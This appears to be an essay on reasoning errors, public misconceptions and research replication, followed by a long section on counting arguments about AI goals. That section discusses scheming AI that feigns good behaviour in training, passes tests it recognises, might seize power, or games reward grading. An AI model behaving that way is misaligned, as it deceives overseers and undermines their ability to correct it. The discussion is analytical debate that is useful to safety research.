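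The way people interpret the word "probability" can't have caused all of the error, because they made the same kind of mistake when placing a bet that didn't require them to interpret it. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people could bet on one of several sequences of colours turning up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, so it could only turn up if the shorter one did. The shorter sequence has about a 12% chance of turning up and the longer one about 8%, but most people bet on the longer one, which has a more typical share of green.

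*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports a large replication with mixed results. Each of the 1,032 participants estimated the size of only one group among 100 people like Linda. On average, they expected 10 bank tellers but 19 feminist bank tellers. The effect didn't appear for James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family. Participants expected 18 Republicans among 100 men like him, and 15 who were both Republicans and artists.

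These findings can be reconciled. Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students estimated both groups, so they could notice that one contained the other. Chandrashekar's participants each saw only one of the questions, so they couldn't contradict themselves, but the stereotype could still inflate their estimates. When we can see both groups, counting people probably helps us apply the rule that a group can't be smaller than a part of it, without stopping the stereotype from influencing us.

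Paying participants improves their accuracy a little. Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments*, combined experiments with 3,276 participants and found that the average rate of correct answers was 45% without payment and 55% with it. Both averages are near 50% because they combine very different experiments, in some of which most people are wrong and in others most are right.

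Letting people talk to each other helps more. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010) reports that errors fell dramatically when people could consult one another, especially in groups of three. This is what we would expect if the right answer is easy to recognise once somebody points it out. If 45% of people find it alone, and anyone who finds it convinces the others, groups of three would be right 83% of the time.

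### Could an experiment show that people are irrational?

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought that no such experiment could show people to be irrational. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), he argued that the standards of good reasoning come from ordinary people's intuitions about particular inferences, organized into a consistent system, much as a linguist works out the grammar of a language from what its speakers find acceptable. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason has to start from the same intuitions. Cohen concluded that the ability must match the standards, and that mistakes must be lapses in using the ability, like a native speaker's slips of the tongue.

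Cohen accepted that experiments can produce illusions, but he thought that in other experiments researchers only tested whether people had learned some statistics, or judged them by the wrong standard. He had developed a rival theory of probability, but Tversky and Kahneman point out that the conjunction rule holds in that theory too, so the usual answer to the Linda problem is still an error under it.

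Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already raised a difficulty for this way of justifying standards. Many people think a coin is due to land on tails after a run of heads, and some would still think so after careful reflection. If intuitions set the standard, this reasoning would be correct for them, and it plainly isn't. Tversky and Kahneman's results with students raise a similar problem. The students compared two arguments, and 65% were more convinced that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles one, than that she is more likely to be a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

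Other reactions fit Cohen's view better. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted a group of doctors with their errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. A student who had accepted the rule explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." These people apparently had the right principle but failed to use it.

Even if Cohen is right about where standards come from, his argument doesn't establish how often people meet them. An accountant who knows how to add but gets most of her sums wrong on Friday afternoons has the ability Cohen describes, but her clients still can't rely on her Friday work. Kahneman and Tversky's *On the study of statistical intuitions* (1982) gives a more modest reason to study such errors, which is that they help show which principles of logic and statistics people find intuitive.

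### Shortcuts for a mind with limited time

Another way to defend human reasoning is to accept that people make mistakes but argue that avoiding them would take too much time and thought. The economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that we should judge decisions by what a mind with limited time and computing power could achieve. *One and Done?* (2014), by Edward Vul and colleagues, applies this idea to people who decide by imagining a few possible outcomes, and argues that very few are often enough.

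Choosing quickly can produce better results than choosing carefully, because it leaves time for more choices. Suppose a person repeatedly has to choose between two options. Imagining an outcome takes her one second and favours the better option 70% of the time, and acting on her choice takes another second. If she imagines one outcome before each choice, she makes 30 choices a minute, of which 21 are right. If she imagines three and goes with the majority, she is right 78% of the time but makes only 15 choices a minute, of which about 12 are right. Even if each wrong choice cancels out a right one, the quicker method gives her a net 12 right choices a minute, compared with about 8.5 for the slower one.

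An ideal reasoner would beat her, but she is using her time well. This complicates Yudkowsky's distinction between errors caused by bias and errors caused by too little computing power, since a mind might be built to take shortcuts because its computing power is limited.

The hasty method also doesn't match the errors in the Linda problem. Someone who imagines too few outcomes should err in both directions, but most of Tversky and Kahneman's students made the same mistake. To explain this, a defender has to say which shortcut people use and why it usually works. Kahneman answers the first question in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*. He argues that when the attribute we want to judge doesn't come to mind easily, we substitute one that does, such as judging resemblance instead of probability. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*,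 instead treat a judgement as a compressed version of a richer set of probabilities.

Resemblance is often a good guide to what is likely, because common things tend to be typical. But noticing that bank tellers include feminist bank tellers takes hardly any time, so limited computing power is a weak excuse for this error. The same defence could also be used to excuse almost any mistake, since we can imagine that avoiding it would have taken too much time or effort. It becomes an explanation only when someone measures the time and effort separately and predicts the errors from them.

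Neither side needs to claim that people are usually wrong. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins quotes the writer Michael Lewis's account that Kahneman and Tversky thought Gigerenzer had made them sound more fatalistic about people than they were. Experimenters choose problems on which intuition and the rules disagree, because those are the informative ones, so the error rates in their experiments don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life.

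### Doing worse than chimpanzees

For its *Misconception Study 2017* (2017), Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that promotes the use of global statistics, surveyed about 12,000 people in 14 rich countries. They answered twelve questions about the state of the world, each with three options. On average they got 2.2 right, whereas guessing would give four. Only 10% got more than four right, compared with the 37% expected from guessing.

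Fifteen percent of the participants got all twelve questions wrong. Someone guessing at random would do so with probability (2/3)¹², or 0.8%. Gapminder concludes that the public holds false beliefs and doesn't just lack knowledge.

Later surveys had similar results. In 2020 Gapminder asked people in four Nordic countries 18 questions. They averaged 3.2 right answers, while random guessing would have averaged six. About 5% got all 18 wrong, compared with fewer than one in a thousand expected from guessing. Gapminder's *Refugee Misconception Study 2023* (2023) reports an average of 2.1 right answers out of nine in seven countries, again worse than random guessing.

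These scores count against the idea that error is just what remains when nobody has learned the truth. The wrong answers even contain information, like those of the student who marked the false statements instead of the true ones. If we asked a random member of the public one of the 2017 questions, ruled out her answer and guessed between the other two options, we would be right 41% of the time. That is better than guessing among all three, and more than twice as good as believing her.

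Gapminder looks for questions that people get wrong, so its surveys don't show that people are mostly wrong about the world. It says it compiles lists of facts that people are consistently wrong about. In 2017 it also dropped a thirteenth question, about what climate experts expect, because 87% of people got it right. Including that question would have raised the average to about 3.1 out of 13, still well below the 4.3 expected from guessing.

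However, Gapminder's selection of questions can't explain the whole result. If everyone guessed at random, about a third of a large sample would get each question right, and Gapminder would be very unlikely to find one that only a tenth got right. Careless answers don't explain the low scores either, because random clicking pulls the average up towards a third.

Some of the errors may come from reasonable caution. Suppose a man vaguely thinks that a minority makes up 2% of the population, but knows that the groups people ask about are typically nearer 20%. If he gives both figures equal weight, he will say 11%. *The psychophysics of society* reports that such hedging accounts for most of the error in individuals' estimates of a population's make-up. *Quirks of cognition* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) also uses general features of cognition to explain why Americans greatly overestimate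 the size of minority groups.

Hedging could lower people's scores on Gapminder's questions too. One question is what share of the world's one-year-olds have had some vaccination, with options of 20%, 50% and 80%. The right answer is 80%, but someone who isn't sure may well choose 50%.

But it doesn't explain answers at the wrong extreme. In a 2021 pilot study, Gapminder asked people in Britain, Japan and Brazil what share of babies in Senegal had received some vaccine. The correct answer was 96%, but two thirds of respondents chose the lowest option, less than 5%. The exact numbers are doubtful because the samples were small and Gapminder had discarded many careless responses. The general pattern is clearer. People were roughly right about Western countries and underestimated progress everywhere else by about half.

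Gapminder notes that vaccination rates really were that low about fifty years ago. Many of these beliefs may therefore have started out true, but people, or the teachers and journalists they learned from, didn't notice when the facts changed.

### Why does anyone believe the truth?

Gapminder's questions concern the kind of subject that Dan Williams expects people to be wrong about. His essay *Why Do People Believe True Things?* uses Joseph Heath's idea of explanatory inversion to treat true belief as what needs explaining. Williams's answer is that people get complicated matters right when they have good institutions and norms, such as those of science, and that these are fragile. Travis Hirschi made a similar, well-known inversion in criminology. In *Causes of Delinquency* (1969), he thought it easy to see why people would break the law and asked instead why most of them don't.

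The idea takes some getting used to. In *Perhaps The Opposite Is Also True*, the blogger Assistant Village Idiot (2025) recommends the essay but admits to reverting, on topic after topic, to asking what has gone wrong and how to fix it.

The argument that error is the default accounts well for ignorance. Nobody is born knowing what share of Senegalese babies have had a vaccine, and we don't need a theory to explain why someone in Osaka has never found out. But the argument is less able to account for scores below chance, which need the explanations of error that Williams offers, such as tribal loyalty and long chains of testimony.

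The philosopher Neil Levy and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier think that people handle testimony better than this debate suggests. Levy argues that fewer people hold clearly false beliefs than surveys imply, and that nearly everyone forms beliefs by trusting some sources over others for good reasons. In one survey, researchers showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which showed more people. About 15% of Trump's voters picked the photograph that obviously showed fewer. They can hardly have believed it, and were more likely expressing support for their side.

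Careless answers also inflate estimates of how many people hold rare beliefs. Suppose 1% of the population believe that the government hides alien visitors under an airport, and 10% of respondents click yes or no at random. Then about 6% will appear to believe it, and about five of those six percentage points will come from random clicks. The same carelessness makes Gapminder's respondents look better informed than they are.

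Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) presents evidence that people are hard to fool. They usually give more weight to their own opinion than to someone else's advice, but listen more when the adviser is competent. Attempts at mass persuasion mostly fail. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Mercier also argues that people who say they believe a rumour may not act as if it were true. In 2016 a rumour spread that a Washington pizzeria was holding children prisoner, and polls suggested that millions of Americans believed it. One man went there with a gun to free them, but others left bad reviews online.

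This evidence is stronger for beliefs that people act on than for those they only repeat. People who are wrong about vaccination in Senegal are not harmed by the mistake, much as Plantinga's Paul can believe in witches without getting eaten. *Belief*, a philosophical paper, accepts that the mind has mechanisms for guarding against deception, but objects that accounts like Mercier's neglect other, less discriminating mechanisms.

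Levy's view also explains how sensible people can go wrong. In 1846 Sir John Franklin's two ships became stuck in the ice of the Canadian Arctic, and the entire crew died in an area the local Inuit regarded as rich in food. The sailors were no less intelligent than the Inuit, but they had learned from people who knew nothing about living there. On this account, whether someone's beliefs are true depends largely on how reliable their sources are, even if they choose those sources carefully. If each person in a chain passes a claim on correctly 95% of the time, it will still be correct after ten retellings only about 60% of the time.

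Williams and Levy therefore agree on more than their slogans suggest. Both think people get true beliefs about complicated subjects from others and would learn little alone. They disagree about how much people distort what they hear to suit themselves. Gapminder's results don't settle this, because loyal partisans and trusting readers of bad news could end up with the same false beliefs about Senegal.

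### How many published findings are true?

Scientific research is a system for correcting such errors, and it also allows a much more exact version of the argument that error is the default. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis worked out what share of positive findings should be true. Let *R* be the number of true hypotheses that scientists test for every false one. Let α be the probability that a test gives a positive result when the hypothesis is false, which is usually 5%. Let 1 − β be the test's power, meaning the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is true. Then

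$$\text{share of positive findings that are true} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{(1-\beta)R + \alpha}.$$

Suppose scientists test 100 true hypotheses and 1,000 false ones. The false ones produce 50 positive results by chance. With 80% power, the true ones produce 80, so 80 of the 130 positive findings (62%) are true. With 20% power, the true ones produce only 20, so 20 of the 70 positive findings (29%) are true.

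Ioannidis also allowed for bias in how researchers analyse and report their data. If they turn a tenth of their negative results into positive ones, studies with 80% power will produce 82 true positive findings and 145 false ones, so only 36% of the positive findings will be true.

This counting argument is much better than one that counts all the equations someone could write, because its weights come from the hypotheses scientists actually test and its formula includes the test that selects among them. A positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by (1 − β)/α. With α at 0.05, that is 16 at 80% power and 4 at 20%. Most positive findings will therefore be true if scientists test more than one true hypothesis for every 16 false ones at 80% power, or for every four at 20%. The formula alone can't be used to work out whether a field meets that threshold.

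Ioannidis assumed plausible values of *R*, the ratio of true to false hypotheses tested, for different kinds of research, but he couldn't observe them. In 2014 Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek instead used the p-values in the abstracts of leading medical journals to estimate that only about 14% of the positive findings were false. Other statisticians disputed this estimate because researchers choose which p-values to report.

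### Repeating the experiments

Repeating studies is a more direct check. The largest recent attempt in the social sciences is SCORE, a programme involving 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate positive results from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Zimmer (2026) quotes Tim Parker, a biologist who didn't take part, as saying that this rate is in line with earlier, smaller projects.

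The 49% replication rate is about twenty times what chance would produce. If none of the original effects had been real, only about 2.5% of the replications should have been significant in the original direction. But the rate is also far lower than readers of published social science would hope, since nearly all the replications should have succeeded if every original effect had been real and as large as reported.

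If a replication detects a real effect 95% of the time and confirms a false one 2.5% of the time, a replication rate of 49% means that about half of the original findings were true. Ioannidis's formula gives that proportion if one hypothesis was true for every 16 false ones and the original tests had 80% power, or if one was true for every four false ones and the tests had 20% power.

Probably more than half of the effects were real. The SCORE teams designed most of their replications to detect effects as large as the original ones, but the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones. A study with a 99.6% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 has only about a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.10, so some of the failed replications were probably tests of real effects that were smaller than first reported. The share of papers that replicated also depends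 on the criterion for success, and ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen criteria.

About 10% of the papers produced a significant result with the opposite pattern, roughly four times as many as chance would produce if there were no effects. Some of these effects may reverse direction between settings, or the replication may have changed something that mattered.

Biomedical research doesn't seem to do better. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported that teams across Brazil had repeated 47 laboratory experiments. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion.

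Published results are also a heavily filtered sample of what scientists find. The SCORE researchers recorded every claim in a set of 200 papers, including those with non-significant results, and about 90% of the results were significant. In Ioannidis's example with 80% power, only 130 of the 1,100 tests, or 12%, would give a positive result. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of tests would. Scientists, reviewers and editors evidently favour positive results, and this selects for true hypotheses only to the extent that they are more likely than false ones to produce such results.

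Replication is a better filter, because the people who repeat a study have less reason to want a particular answer. If half of published findings are true, the same assumptions imply that about 97% of those that pass one such replication are true. Only 29% of findings from tests with 20% power are true in Ioannidis's example, but among those that replicated, the share would be 94%.

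## The argument that most possible AI goals are the wrong ones

Researchers can check what people believe about vaccination or whether a published finding replicates, but they can't yet check what an AI system far more capable than any person would want. Some writers have instead tried to predict this from the number of goals such a system could have. They argue that only a tiny fraction of possible goals would leave people alive and well, so an AI system powerful enough to get its way will probably have the wrong goals.

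Yudkowsky laid the groundwork for this view in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), which includes a map of possible minds with all of humanity as one small dot. He thinks it is a trick question to ask what AIs will be like, because the word "AI" covers too many different designs. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, whose cells share the molecular machine that makes ATP.

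Yudkowsky considers every mind that a trillion bits or less could specify. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone, but the number of ways to set them has about 301 billion digits. He reasons that a claim about all of these minds has a chance to be false for each mind it covers, while a claim that at least one of them has some trait has just as many chances to be true.

The count is less decisive than it looks, since some claims hold for every mind in the space. For example, no mind will ever finish listing the prime numbers. Still, his conclusion is sensible and quite modest. We should ask what a particular mind's makeup would cause it to do, rather than assume that all minds do something or that none do. This counts equally against the claim that every sufficiently intelligent machine will be kind and the claim that none will.

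### From possible minds to likely ones

Bostrom later called a similar idea the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Like the 2008 essay, the thesis is about what is possible.

Gyges finds the step from possible to likely in Yudkowsky's later writing. In 2013 Yudkowsky discussed a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with a "randomly generated utility function", a random rule for scoring outcomes. He thought it would do nothing we would find worthwhile, because a random rule would be unlikely to favour a civilisation of people leading interesting lives. Gyges regards this as proof that the case for AI doom is a counting argument.

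In that passage, though, Yudkowsky describes only what a random draw would produce, and he is surely right about that. He and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), writing that however people train a mature AI, its preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". This is the predictive reading, and it depends on step 4, the premise that nothing in training favours the target.

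Gyges points out that the closest engineers come to a random draw is a large neural network with random weights and no training, which outputs noise. So if training were like a random draw, it would produce no mind at all, let alone a hostile one. Engineers evidently select very strongly among the possible networks, using human writing and lessons from their earlier systems.

A defender can accept all this and answer that training selects for ability but doesn't determine goals. This is fair, but the argument then depends on what training does to goals, and the number with 301 billion digits no longer matters.

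### Many reasons to paint a barn

On the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there are "many ways to perform well in training", which is a better argument than the size of the space of possible goals. Suppose someone trains an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up liking smooth arm movements, approving looks from the owner, bright colours, or all of these. Each motive leads to a red barn in training, but they would lead to very different behaviour if the AI became much smarter or gained more control over its surroundings.

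This argument counts only the motives that survive training, so it already allows for one selection process. But it gives no reason to think training is more likely to produce the bad motives in that group than the good ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares support it with a case in which selection missed. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but most people don't try to have as many children as they can, and nobody queues around the block to donate sperm. In an online poll, more than 1,500 people considered paying a dollar for a million children to be born with one of their chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of having about 21,700 children. Only 51% accepted. (Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously, since the offer came from a "shady superbeing" and the respondents were mostly Yudkowsky's followers on Twitter.)

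One real case like this is stronger evidence than any number of possible goals, because it is an actual result of a selection process. Its relevance to AI depends on how similar natural selection is to AI training. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not have made them want it. An AI system that learns from human writing acquires concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on.

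Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than evolution. If careful, friendly people had bred humans for friendliness, he would expect the humans they produced to be friendly, at least across the range of behaviour we know. He expects this to stop being true somewhere far beyond current human abilities.

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered with the example of tigers. Tigers are bright orange because the animals they hunt see orange poorly, so selection shaped their coats only as far as their prey could see. Engineers would likewise shape only what they can observe. Plantinga made much the same point with Paul's harmless belief in witches. The argument gives good reason to be unsure about traits that training can't detect, but it doesn't establish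 that they are dangerous.

### Carlsmith's two arguments for scheming

Scheming would make hidden goals more dangerous, because a schemer's good behaviour in training would be no evidence of good goals. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith sets out a counting argument for expecting it. He has in mind systems that learn from reward, a score for what they do that training pushes them to raise. An episode is roughly the period whose results affect the score. What he calls the strict argument goes as follows:

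1. To earn high reward without scheming, a system needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any goal that concerns what happens after the episode, because doing well now gives it a chance to pursue that goal later.
3. So among the systems that earn high reward, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect gradient descent to produce a schemer.

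Carlsmith puts more trust in a hazy version of the argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a system to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so he thinks the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid them. He admits that this is "not especially principled".

In a February 2024 essay for AI Optimists, Belrose and Pope reply that both versions prove too much. Their parody about networks that overfit has the same form as the strict argument, and it has a hazy version too. There are many ways for a network to fit its examples and fail on everything else, yet trained networks usually generalise. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

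Carlsmith replied to the AI Optimists essay in a comment with an example. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he went to a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to assign a high probability to his having eaten Chinese food. We then learn that the city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and that Bob played golf last week. Counting venues would have led us to guess that he went to the cinema, but Carlsmith doubts that this should much change our estimate that he ate Chinese food.

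If we think Bob is equally likely to pick a place at random or a type of place at random, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 62%. He had a one-in-three chance of playing golf if he picks by type, but only one in eleven if he picks by place, so learning that he played golf lowers the chance of Chinese food to 46%. That is still hefty, as Carlsmith says. But if we kept finding that Bob's choices had nothing to do with the number of places, the chance would settle at a third, and the thousand Chinese restaurants would no longer affect it.

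We have far more than one such observation about neural networks, which have generalised well on many tasks. So the number of possible schemers deserves little weight if this means the number of functions they could compute. A substantial chance of scheming might remain, but only because scheming would be one of a few kinds of outcome and we would know little about what decides between them, which is also why Chinese food kept a one-third chance.

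Ebenezer Dukakis, a commenter on the essay, replied that researchers spent years learning how to stop networks overfitting, and that the first networks able to scheme may likewise do so before anyone has learned to prevent it. This is a reasonable worry, but researchers' techniques can't be the only reason networks avoid overfitting. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, random weights that fitted enough examples typically did fairly well on new ones, without any training method.

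### Are goals parts or summaries?

Belrose and Pope also reject the principle of indifference outright. They argue that it works for coins and dice only because people design them that way. If we spread probability evenly over all the orientations a falling die could take, we would expect it to land balanced on a corner.

Carlsmith answers with the example of a murder in a town of 1,000 people. If we know only that one of them is the killer, it seems right to give each person about one chance in a thousand of being guilty, even though the killer wasn't picked by lottery. But this works because there is an obvious list of townspeople, and nobody has such a list of goals. "Help people" could be one entry or a million, depending on how finely we divide it.

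Huemer's rule might rescue the argument, because it assigns equal probabilities to the possibilities that explain the rest. Suppose an AI system has a separate "goal slot" that directs everything else it does. The slot's content would then explain the system's behaviour, so we could assign equal probabilities to the possible contents. The parody counts behaviours instead, so it would no longer be parallel.

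Belrose and Pope deny that systems are built this way. They think that describing a system as having a goal summarises a pattern in its behaviour, so the goal is not a separate part that could be drawn at random. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that a fully separate slot would be inefficient because the system would have to keep information that was useful only for goals it didn't have.

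They add that even an explicit objective inside a system may have little to do with what the system ends up pursuing. They imagine hospital software in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second program picks the one that looks least likely to end in a lawsuit. Given enough proposals, they expect the second program to pick a useless one that happens to score well, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating. They don't expect the software to blackmail the managers into cancelling all surgery.

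That seems right about the hospital software, whose second program has learned only what past lawsuits looked like, but it is less convincing about systems that plan. Carlsmith buys a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there and knows the ticket will help, so his goal explains the purchase. Another commenter considered a chess program. We could list its moves, but "it is trying to win" is a much shorter description and lets us predict moves we have never seen it make.

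Belrose told Matthew Barnett, who had raised a similar doubt, that the discussion of goals was a fallback. If the principle of indifference is invalid, she said, the counting argument fails whatever goals are. She is right about the strict argument. But even if goals are only summaries of behaviour, we can still ask how a system will behave in situations that training didn't cover.

Belrose and Pope are rather optimistic on that question. They write that evolution and gradient descent need only produce systems that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to encounter. In reply, a commenter pointed to birth rates such as South Korea's, which had fallen to 0.78 children per woman among people living in conditions that natural selection had not prepared them for.

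### Counting implementations instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope had made a basic mathematical mistake by counting functions instead of ways of implementing them. Counting implementations favours simple functions and so predicts that networks will generalise, so the parody doesn't apply to his version of the argument.

In a 2022 talk, Hubinger had used such a count as a reason to expect scheming. He compared AI systems that behave well in training to three kinds of Christian. Christ wants what God wants because he is made that way. Martin Luther wants to follow the Bible, whatever it turns out to contain. Blaise Pascal, who argued that belief in God was a good bet, behaves well for what he will gain. Hubinger reasoned that there is essentially one way to be Christ and a few ways to be Luther, since Luther can identify the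 Bible in different ways. There are many more ways to be Pascal, because almost any long-term aim will do, so specifying a Pascal probably takes fewer bits.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, thinks this replaces a bad count with one that nobody can carry out. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he argues that a sound version would have to compare the volume of weight settings that lead to scheming with the volume of those that don't. Hubinger agrees that nobody understands the space of weight settings well enough to do this. If Hubinger's count instead uses Solomonoff's weighting of computer programs, Turner considers it even less relevant than a count of functions, which at least has something to do with neural networks.

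Turner had himself written two papers that he now counts among the irrelevant counting arguments. A commenter on his post objected that Hubinger and others had never endorsed the count of functions that Turner attacked. The objection is fair, and Hubinger did show that the parody doesn't apply to every counting argument. But Hubinger also granted that he had no airtight proof and that many of his assumptions could be wrong. Turner seems right on the central point, because we can't tell which of the two volumes is larger without an estimate of them.

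Turner limits his claim to systems trained to predict text and then adjusted lightly with human feedback. He excludes systems deliberately trained to act on their own, which now include many of the leading systems.

### When any goal would earn full marks

Zack Davis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, reviewed Belrose and Pope's essay favourably and asked what the correct argument would look like. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. A list of goals that starts with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness". Equally, "the goal is" is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", if whatever random bits come next can fill the gap.

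A little algebra makes this precise. Suppose that each extra bit halves a system's weight, and that *n* bits specify the machinery all capable systems share. Let *j* be the number of further bits needed to name the intended goal, and *s* the number needed to make a system scheme. Schemers can have any goal, and the weights of all the goals add up to one, so

$$\frac{\text{weight of all schemers}}{\text{weight of systems with the intended goal}} = \frac{2^{-(n+s)}}{2^{-(n+j)}} = 2^{\,j-s}.$$

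The number of possible goals has cancelled out. If specifying the intended goal takes 20 bits and specifying scheming takes 5, schemers are about 33,000 times more likely than systems with the intended goal. Swapping the two bit counts reverses the ratio.

Both numbers are open to dispute. If a system has already learned what helpfulness is from human writing, specifying it as the goal may take only a few bits. Byrnes agrees that a random network is unlikely to be able to deceive people or plan far ahead. But the debate is about powerful systems that already have these abilities, so he thinks scheming adds little complexity. He also grants that scheming takes extra computation, because a schemer has to track both the truth and its cover story, but he thinks this may hardly matter. Carlsmith suspects that the extra computation outweighs what a schemer saves by having a simpler goal.

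The formula also assumes that training can't distinguish one schemer from another. Byrnes defends this by arguing that every goal fits the training data if the system is capable enough. Even a system that wanted to maximise blackness would do best by giving the right answers for now and acting later. The overfitting parody has no equivalent argument, because a network that overfits fails on new test cases and engineers notice. A capable schemer would pass those cases too if it could recognise a test. More examples wouldn't eliminate it, because they eliminate a bad hypothesis only when it gets some of them wrong.

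The premise that makes schemers so numerous is that a schemer would behave the same way whatever its goal. Carlsmith's report credits Katja Grace, another AI researcher, with noticing that, if so, training does nothing to hold the goal in place. The goal could drift while the system kept scoring perfectly in training. Scheming would then be a poor way to protect a goal, and a system that understood this would have less reason to scheme. Carlsmith doesn't find this decisive, since a schemer might tolerate some drift if it expected worse changes otherwise.

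### What else the argument would rule out

Another commenter told Davis that, under any reasonable weighting of the ways a network could generalise from its examples, the ways that lead to wrong goals vastly outweigh the ways that lead to the goals we want.

Davis asked why that wouldn't rule out everything deep learning does well, such as classifying images, synthesising speech or answering questions in ordinary language. Chatbots trained to follow instructions only in English also follow them in other languages. He also mentioned a game-playing agent that ran to the right instead of collecting a coin, until researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of its training episodes. The agent then learned to collect coins, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes.

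Byrnes can reply to Davis that image classifiers don't scheme. He accepts that counting gives negligible evidence of doom if scheming is ruled out for other reasons. Byrnes's comment persuaded Davis to lower his rating of Belrose and Pope's essay from +9 to +1.

The appeal to every reasonable measure faces a more serious objection. Those measures also apply to image classifiers, so anyone who relies on them must explain why the same measures favour good generalisation there and bad generalisation for goals. Davis doesn't conclude that AI is safe, because he thinks the simplest rule that fits the training data may not be the one we want. But he thinks the argument for that has to be based on how networks learn.

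The argument also depends on how much of the space of possible goals counts as success. Carlsmith accepts that a superintelligence optimising the whole future for slightly wrong values could produce a nearly worthless world. But he thinks it would be enough to have an AI system that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power, even if it isn't fit to be a dictator. It could do so from quite alien motives. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they are reliable enough for many uses.

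Carlsmith's target is surely much larger than the target of perfect values, but its size helps less if one failure could be catastrophic. If a system had a 99.9% chance of turning down each opportunity to seize power, independently of the others, it would have only about a 37% chance of turning down all of 1,000 opportunities. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he too finds it alarming that we might have to depend on systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

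### Random chords and animals with legs

In May 2026 a post on LessWrong compared predictions about AI goals with Bertrand's random chords. The writer argued that describing an AI system's goals flattens a complicated mind onto a simpler map, which can distort sizes, much as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. A set of goals that fills most of the map may be only a small part of what training would produce.

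A commenter objected that almost every way of spreading probability over possible goals gives human happiness a tiny share. The writer replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments. The reply is apt, because "almost every way" requires a way to weight the different ways of spreading probability, and nobody had supplied one.

The commenter then proposed a more definite starting point, every possible setting of the weights in an enormous neural network of a standard design. The commenter argued that some settings would be superintelligent, and that a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. The writer agreed that this was more reasonable, but asked the commenter to consider all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Most of these organisms would be blobs of brain, and hardly any would have legs. Yet most real animals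 that intelligent have legs, because natural selection favours legs.

So a target can be tiny on a reasonable measure and still be what selection usually produces. The example doesn't show that training favours friendliness the way life on land favours legs. The writer admitted that we don't really know how hard it is to set up a selection process that reliably produces systems that don't kill us.

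The commenter's figures, offered only as an illustration, make the number of possible networks look unimportant. The commenter puts the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. For a network built on one that has already learned from existing data, the chance rises to about 20%, and after further training to maybe 50%. If the first figure were a billion times smaller, there would be no obvious reason to change the 50%. The commenter agreed that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds.

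### Arguments that do not count

Some people expect dangerous goals for reasons that don't depend on counting possible goals. Barnett thought both of Carlsmith's arguments were weak, but still thought it was far too early to put the chance of scheming at 0.1%. He told Belrose that a more plausible reason to expect scheming is that companies may train AI systems in ways that reward it. She replied that she didn't need to address that possibility without a concrete proposal.

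Christiano, who has long warned of an AI takeover, raised a more specific worry in November 2026. He argued that training rewards systems for high scores instead of for helping people, which may teach them to game the grading.

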